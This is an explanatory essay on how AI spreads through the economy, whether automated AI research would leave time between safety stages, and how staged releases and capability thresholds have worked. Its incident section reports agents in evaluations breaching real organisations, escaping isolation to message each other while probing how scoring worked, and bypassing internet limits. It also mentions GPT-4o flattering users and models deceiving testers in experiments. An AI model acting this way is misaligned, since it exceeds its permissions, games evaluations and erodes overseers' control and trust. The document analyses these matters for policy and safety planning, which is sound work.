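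Factories in those places also changed their equipment and workforce within ten years. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the familiar long delay. Their results suggest that national gains came slowly because most factories lacked cheap power, while those that had it adapted quickly.

Sarma and colleagues cite this study, along with David's, for a lag of two to four decades. That figure may be right for the whole country, but its relevance to AI depends on what caused the lag. If factories were slow because they had to reorganise, companies that use AI may be slow for the same reason. If they were slow because they lacked cheap power, the transition to AI may be faster, since anyone with an internet connection can use it. Even so, "within ten years" is not very fast. The census data came at ten-year intervals, so they cannot show whether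 the changes took two years or nine.

### Shorter waits, uneven use

Other technologies have taken even longer to spread between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Their 2008 draft gives an average of 47 years and a median of 35. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet.

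Comin and Hobijn inferred most of these adoption dates from the shape of each country's growth curve rather than observing them directly. Use of a technology grows fast soon after it arrives and then slows, so a curve that is flattening quickly suggests a recent start. The method gave plausible and precise dates for 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology. The researchers discarded another 394 because the estimated dates were more than a decade before the technology was invented.

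They also found that the wait shortened by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. That trend started long before computers, but it can't continue indefinitely. If a technology invented in 1980 took 15 years to reach a typical country, one invented in about 2015 would arrive with no wait at all (15 ÷ 4.3 is about 3.5 decades). The trend is a reason to expect AI to arrive quickly almost everywhere, but it can't reliably predict when.

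Adoption includes both when a technology arrives in a country and how intensively it is used there. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the research to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag before arrival fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. But once a technology had arrived, developing economies used it only about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. This gap showed signs of closing for the newest technologies.

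Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow the familiar S-curve when researchers count how much each adopter uses them. A country can keep adding telephones for decades, so the year of its first call is a poor guide to how much business people there do by telephone.

### Many users, few working hours

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether ChatGPT's early growth, to 100 million users within two months of its launch, proves that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies, as is often claimed. They point out that the usual chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with Spotify, which at first required an invitation. The early figure also includes many people who were just curious. A year later, they write, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users.

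That slowdown did not last. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they say that "deployment is not diffusion", because the number of people who can use a system does not measure how often they use it or what for. For example, a majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

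They also report that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the first release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that figure for free users only. After GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically in August 2025, the share rose to 7 percent among free users and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Much of the barrier was therefore that most people never opened the model menu. OpenAI could remove that barrier with one product update, but few barriers inside a hospital or a bank are that simple to remove.

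Narayanan's slides show how wide use can have a small economic effect. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The effect on productivity is roughly the share of hours multiplied by the time saved in each. The slides give a gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about 25 percent of the time in those hours. Doubling the number of users would add little to that gain if the new users used AI only occasionally.

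Business surveys need similar care. The US Census Bureau originally asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from about 4 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in autumn 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and use on that measure rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). Joining the two series makes use appear to more than double in about a year, mostly because of the new wording.

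Large companies have moved faster, with little sign of it in their profits so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Only 37 percent of respondents reported any effect on earnings before interest and tax, about the same as the year before.

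Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose writing code takes a share *s* of the work behind each release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases is then multiplied by:

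1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8)

If *s* is 36 percent, the result is 1.3, which matches the 30 percent increase in the study. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56 percent (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56), because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and approve it. Other explanations are possible, such as developers writing more code that nobody needs.

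Individuals can therefore adopt AI quickly while organisations change slowly. One person can start using a chatbot in an evening, but a company may have to change who reviews the work, who is responsible for mistakes and what its customers are willing to buy. If AI also takes over testing and review, less of the work is left that AI doesn't speed up, and output could rise quickly, much as factories gained more once they stopped arranging their machines around the old drive shafts.

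Organisations may have to adapt before AI brings large productivity gains, but some important social changes happen without that adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor write that most observers did not expect the spread of AI companions or the mental health problems some people develop after long conversations with chatbots. Both came from personal use at home.

### Harm before release

Companies normally use a model internally before releasing it to the public, and they start testing it even earlier. Staff may use a model for months before customers can, including to write code for AI research. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor state that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Several incidents in 2026 count against the second half of that claim.

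In June, an AI agent still in testing or training reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not determine until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

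METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

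Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations, the earliest in April, during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026).

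On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work on its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

None of these agents was working for a customer. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim could reply that a model with tools and a possible route to the internet is already in use, whatever its developer calls it. The failures were also in the controls around the models, and Narayanan and Kapoor want many of the limits on AI to be external. This is a reasonable defence of their emphasis on control, but counting such a model as in use moves the start of deployment back to the first time a developer lets a model act through tools, which can be long before any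 product exists.

Sarma and colleagues' three stages fit these cases better. The researchers advise basing safety and security measures on capability, which can be dangerous before wide deployment. Labour and education policy can wait for evidence of economic change. The incidents show that a rule that takes effect only at release can come too late, since Hugging Face had to deal with the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible. They do not show that testing is riskier than public release, which gives far more people the chance to misuse a model.

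## Would AI that automates AI research leave time between stages?

A safety rule tied to capability levels works only if people have time between one level and the next to test the new system, agree on what the results mean and build the safeguards it needs. This can take months even when everyone follows the plan. If AI took over AI research, the levels might arrive too close together for anyone to finish this work. That depends on whether the extra research better AI can do outweighs the growing difficulty of finding each further improvement.

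### When doublings speed up

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. The economist Charles Jones published a model of technical progress in 1995 that several groups now apply to AI. In this model, software improves at the rate:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × R^λ

The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β = 1, a research team of constant size adds the same amount to A every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling the progress takes four times the effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

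While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy equipment. Once AI does all of it, better software means more or better researchers on the same computers, so the simplest assumption is that R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β + λ)

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of A^(λ − β). As the software improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this comparison as the ratio r = λ/β, which is how many times software doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β(1 − r)) times as long as the last.

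Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling after automation takes 12 months. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as good.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 3 months | 16 days | About 40 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 28 months | 78 months | About 363 months |

At r = 1.5, if a safety team began a six-month test after the fifth doubling, the software would go through the remaining five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, by the time the team finished. At r = 0.7, each stage lasts longer than the one before, so a phased plan gets easier to follow.

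The time between stages also depends on the starting speed. If automation made research eight times as fast from the first day, every figure in the table would be an eighth as large. The first five doublings would take about 12 months at r = 0.7, compared with 34 months at r = 1.5 without the initial speedup. Even if progress eventually slows, planners could have very little time in the early stages, when safeguards are least developed.

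The model does not represent experiments separately, though they need computing power and time, and it sets no limit on how good software can get. It also assumes that AI does all the research from the start, although companies are more likely to hand over the work piece by piece.

### Is r above 1?

The research group Forethought tried to estimate the speed and size of such an acceleration in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* It ran many simulations that varied r, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. The values of r ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of about 1.2. Forethought treated equal proportional steps within that range as equally likely, so r is above 1 in about 58 percent of cases. The initial speed-up ranged from 2 to 32 times.

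Forethought's researchers estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. They assumed that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before reaching its limits, which they equate to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the researchers called the estimates of these limits "especially speculative". The estimates came largely from interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. He agreed that a wider range would be fair and would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

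*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r from the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, which puts r at 1, on the dividing line. The paper also lists other estimates of efficiency growth, from 2.5-fold a year for the largest models to tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, those two figures would give an r of about 0.8 and 2.1 respectively.

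The historical data therefore can't settle whether doublings would speed up. The data also come from years when people did nearly all the research, and AI systems doing research may have different strengths. For example, they might be excellent at finding small improvements that soon run out, which would make r fall as they worked.

### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers learn much of what they know by training models and seeing what happens. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. If AI added a million automated researchers but no more chips, they could spend most of their time waiting for results.

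How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula in which T is thinking, E is experiments and ρ measures how easily one can stand in for the other:

R = (½T^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If T and E both start at 1 and ρ is negative, research effort cannot rise above 2^(−1/ρ) without more experiments, however much thinking AI does. At ρ = −1 that limit is 2, so even unlimited thinking would only double research effort. At ρ = −0.25 the limit is 16, and when ρ is zero or higher there is no limit.

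In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily thinking can replace computing power in AI research, using the spending of leading AI companies. They found that it could do so quite easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

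People who expect fast growth reply that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, and that better researchers choose more informative ones. This argument works if results from small experiments carry over to large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large models much more than small ones, which suggests that new methods may need more computing power before they show a benefit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found such methods because they expected to have ever larger computers. With a fixed supply of computing power, researchers might look for different methods.

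Some of the slower steps are physical. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish the software feedback loop from the loops that work through better chip designs and higher chip production. New software can run on existing machines the same day, but chipmakers must build factories before they can produce many more chips. An acceleration that depended on new chip factories would leave governments more time than one that needed only software.

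Progress could also speed up and then stall. Suppose a company trains models with two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient without improving the other. The computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency only nearly doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI is better at improving things that a computer can check quickly. A government that saw progress slow after a spurt might relax its controls shortly before AI learned to improve the other process.

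### Smooth progress can still be too fast

A *takeoff* is the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A continuous takeoff produces systems at every level in between, while a discontinuous one skips several levels at once. In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow rather than fast if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. At 3 percent annual growth, world output takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any economic change on record.

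A sudden jump in AI capability and a fast but smooth rise cause different problems for a phased plan. If AI jumps from level 2 to level 6, there is never a level 4 system on which to run the tests planned for that level. If AI passes through every level in three months, people can test a level 4 system, but a safeguard that takes a year to build will arrive too late. More frequent testing helps with a smooth rise only if people can respond quickly to the results, while a jump requires safeguards that are in place before there are any results.

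Outsiders may not be able to tell which kind they are seeing. At r = 1.5, a company could improve its internal models smoothly through five doublings in six months and release only the final model. Customers and regulators would see a sudden 32-fold jump.

Christiano long expected a fairly gradual takeoff. In September 2026, he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

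The time each trip around the feedback loop takes also limits growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the *generation time* and shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential with a constant generation time. For example, if each generation takes three months and successive generations improve the software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, the software is 1,024 times as good after one year.

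In that example, a company that tests each new generation gets only four chances in the year to stop, and the last generation brings four doublings. Gates between generations would be easier to enforce than gates at every doubling, because each training run has a definite start. But the safety team would have to judge a system up to 16 times as good as the last one it tested.

### The timetable in *AI 2027*

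*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, laid out this kind of acceleration as a sequence of dated milestones. Its supporting forecast compared how fast research would go at each milestone with how fast people would do it without AI.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the programming of the best engineers, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 times |
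| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human researchers | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence: far better than people at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

The gaps between milestones shrink from five months to three and then to one. At 250 times the normal speed, a week would bring nearly five years of ordinary research progress. A government that reviewed the evidence once a month could miss a whole stage.

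A self-assessment of the scenario's 2025 predictions, made in early 2026, found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at very roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after the scenario's publication instead of 23, in early 2028. If the later gaps stretched by the same factor, superintelligence would follow about 14 months after that instead of nine. But the later gaps depend on how strongly AI speeds up research, which the 2025 results barely tested, so a late start is weak evidence that the later stages would be slow.

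The group's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, replaced the single timetable with simulations. In these, AI first automates coding and then *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. The last stage is an intelligence explosion, whose speed depends partly on whether each improvement in AI raises research taste enough to speed up the next one. The stages stay in order, but the time between them can vary from months to many years.

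### A milestone met on schedule

By its own measure, OpenAI reached the first milestone on its AI research roadmap on time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's Sam Altman set two goals in October 2025: an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

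OpenAI set and defined the goal, judged whether it had succeeded, and supplied all the supporting data. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since records began in January 2025, although they also had much more computing power. Researchers' requests to other teams for technical help fell on one internal channel.

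These figures show heavy use of AI but don't measure how much it sped up research. An agent can spend eight hours on something a person would do in one, or on something nobody needed. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these numbers because the least automatable work becomes the bottleneck.

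On 17 September, Anthropic published a similar measure, the R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without any human in the loop). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above AL3, where AI does large pieces of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

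To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then examined how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. The index is therefore self-reported, since Claude rated how much of the work Claude was doing. The rise is too large to be only a grading error, but an outside team should repeat the ratings before anyone uses 26 percent as a trigger.

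Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Suppose each percentage point of the index stands for one percent of the time research takes. If the work Claude leads took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that human code review had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

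Human attention is also scarce in safety monitoring. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time. The company's monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review and passed about 50 to people. If the number of agents grew tenfold, Anthropic would need many more reviewers or much more trust in AI that checks other AI.

### Is the feedback loop already strong enough?

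Cunningham and colleagues tested whether AI could already keep accelerating its own progress without more people or computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. When r is 1, doubling research effort doubles efficiency. To keep growth going, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by roughly 15 percent.

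They estimated the actual effect by comparing two Claude models 16 points apart. When the older model came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. If the true gain was twofold, the estimate falls to about 4 percent per point.

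But the threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent that Anthropic's figure implies. An average over 16 points also would not show a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. Their result is decent evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining over that period as a whole, but it is not decent evidence that this will remain true for another year.

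Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Larger computers and bigger budgets could account for part of the twofold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, and Naam's figures from OpenAI point to much slower growth. METR's estimate and Naam's figures could both be right, since an AI company's models can improve quickly on clear technical problems while its researchers still struggle to hand everyday work over to them.

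*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. A system must help produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue through a series of systems. Neither OpenAI's usage figures nor Anthropic's index measures whether this is happening.

### Acting before the answer is clear

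In a September 2026 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others urged governments to prepare before this question is settled. As GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises it, full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI, and could compress years of progress into months or less.

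Going from thousands to millions is a thousandfold increase in research effort, but it would make research a thousand times faster only if λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, the speedup would be about 32-fold, before accounting for any shortage of computing power for experiments. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the paper accepts that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. The paper's evidence includes OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures, so it is not an independent check on them. Still, even a 32-fold speedup would be much too fast for a plan that allows a year for each phase.

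The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large organisations: making existing systems larger, finding new methods, combining many AI agents, and recursive improvement. It suggests that the arrival of AGI might not be a single transformative step. A roadmap that covers only recursive improvement could miss progress along another route, such as a large group of agents that outperforms any one of its members.

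A gate placed at full automation could also come too late. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because its argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. In the model, too, the time between levels can start to shrink before AI has replaced every human researcher.

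*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. It suggests that better access to company data would help, since the public now depends mostly on what companies choose to release. A measure such as the time between model improvements of equal size would be more useful to planners than the share of code that AI writes, because it shows directly how much time they have left.

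A company that pauses research to gain time may pause only part of it. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models on 7 August, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

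## Have companies' staged releases and safety thresholds worked as planned?

AI companies were releasing models in steps long before OpenAI restricted its work on Astra. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore chose a *staged release*, in which a developer gives access in steps, by model size, function or user group. OpenAI published the smallest version first and held back the larger ones while it studied the risks.

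| Release date | Parameters | Credibility of the text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The credibility scores come from a Cornell University survey that OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. The last date comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

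OpenAI hoped a staged release would give it time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Four outside groups helped: Cornell studied how easily the model's text fooled readers, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect the text.

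The Middlebury team showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI estimated in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a useful detector would have to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, but by November its own detector caught only about 95 percent of GPT-2's text. If such a detector also mislabeled 5 percent of human writing, and 10,000 of a million posts were fake, it would flag 9,500 fake posts and 49,500 genuine ones.

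OpenAI released the full model anyway, because it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" and readers found the largest version only slightly more convincing than the one before. Both reasons are weak. Misuse could go unnoticed if nobody can reliably detect machine-written text. And a company that compares each version only with the previous one could reach a dangerous model through many small steps without ever seeing a large difference.

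By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times the size of the largest version. Within days of the August release, two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Holding back the last version protected very little by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

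### What a step can teach

OpenAI went on to make releasing in small steps its general approach, which it calls *iterative deployment*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it. Users also find problems that a company's testers miss. In April 2025, for example, ChatGPT users complained that an update to GPT-4o had made it flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

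The approach worked in that case because the harm appeared quickly and OpenAI could undo the release. If a company releases a new model every three months and a harm takes a year to appear, four more models will be in use by the time the company can learn from it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes a model's *weights* (the trained parameters), anyone can keep a copy, so the company can't undo the release if it later discovers a harm.

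A model's weights can also leak before their planned release. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Serious research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks to years, so the leak left almost no time for the studies that the delay was meant to allow.

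Companies choose who gets early access, so researchers who publish unflattering results may fear losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users instead. That would make it easier to report problems, but the company could still go ahead with the release. OpenAI said in 2019 that a partner's findings or evidence of misuse might change its plans for GPT-2, but it did not specify what finding would be bad enough.

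### Gates based on capability

Companies wrote frontier safety frameworks to fill that gap by naming such findings in advance. Each gate in a framework has five parts, which the biological weapons rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy illustrates:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat | Someone with basic technical training makes a weapon that could kill many people |
| Capability threshold | The model would significantly help a person with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use one |
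| Evaluation | Staff and outside experts test how much the model helps |
| Required safeguard | Filters that block dangerous answers, and stronger protection against theft of the weights |
| Consequence | Anthropic does not release the model until the safeguards are in place |

A safety threshold fails if any part of the process behind it fails. The company might overlook a threat, use a test that underestimates the model's capabilities, install a filter that users can get around, or decide at the last step to go ahead anyway.

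Holden Karnofsky, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, popularised the general idea as *if-then commitments*. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the company delays deployment if necessary (Karnofsky, 2024). The main attraction, according to his paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, is that people can support such a rule without agreeing on how near the danger is. Someone who expects AI to help build weapons within two years and someone who expects it in thirty can sign the same commitment, since it requires little of the second person until the capability arrives.

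Participants at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 had already discussed similar commitments, as had scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety the following March. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including "as appropriate, before and during training", according to *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025). The essay *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* says that a 2024 paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others also recommended if-then commitments. One reader of the essay asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope that everyone could stop there.

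Another critic thinks companies have already passed the point where they would once have promised to stop. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the triggers someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI system that deceives people or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, at least in experiments, so the essay calls for a pause. One could reply that some of these triggers would have been badly chosen, since a model that deceives a tester in a contrived experiment may pose little danger. But anyone can say this whenever a trigger becomes inconvenient, so the reply is more convincing if a company drops a trigger well before its models come near it.

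Karnofsky also argued, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, that companies should publish risk frameworks early and improve them with experience, much as they do with products. This is sensible for tests and safeguards, which were immature when the first frameworks appeared. Revising a company's promise to stop is riskier, because the reason to make that promise early is that it will be harder to make later.

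### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered harmless systems, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but helped an attacker no more than a search engine would. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act on their own. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher undefined but promised to define each level before its models reached the one below.

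Anthropic dropped that last promise in March 2025 because "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to a dangerous level in biology and far from one in AI research, so a single number for the whole model made little sense. Instead, Anthropic would review its full list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its set of safeguards, which is what an ASL had meant since October 2024.

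Testing on schedule also proved harder than expected. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It also hadn't shown that its models were far enough below a threshold, because its methods couldn't measure the required safety margin. These failures were small and self-reported. Anthropic then lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests.

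Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. This was a precaution. The company had not shown that the model crossed the biological weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out, although it had done so for every earlier model. Anthropic later described the policy behind these safeguards as a "forcing function", meaning a deadline that makes different departments work together, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives the ASL-3 safeguards as the example. The claim is plausible, because staff knew months ahead that they couldn't release a sufficiently capable model without filters and better security, and they had both ready when the model arrived.

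But eight days before that release, Anthropic had narrowed the threats ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that a novice who wants to make a weapon is much more likely to trick the public model into helping than to steal its weights. That is a fair argument about this threat, though it would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

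### From a promise to a goal

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge.

Anthropic explains why in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (8 July 2026). If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. MarketNews' *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a repost of the February announcement, adds that capability thresholds had proved blurrier than expected, regulation had moved slowly, and no company could realistically meet the highest safeguards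 alone.

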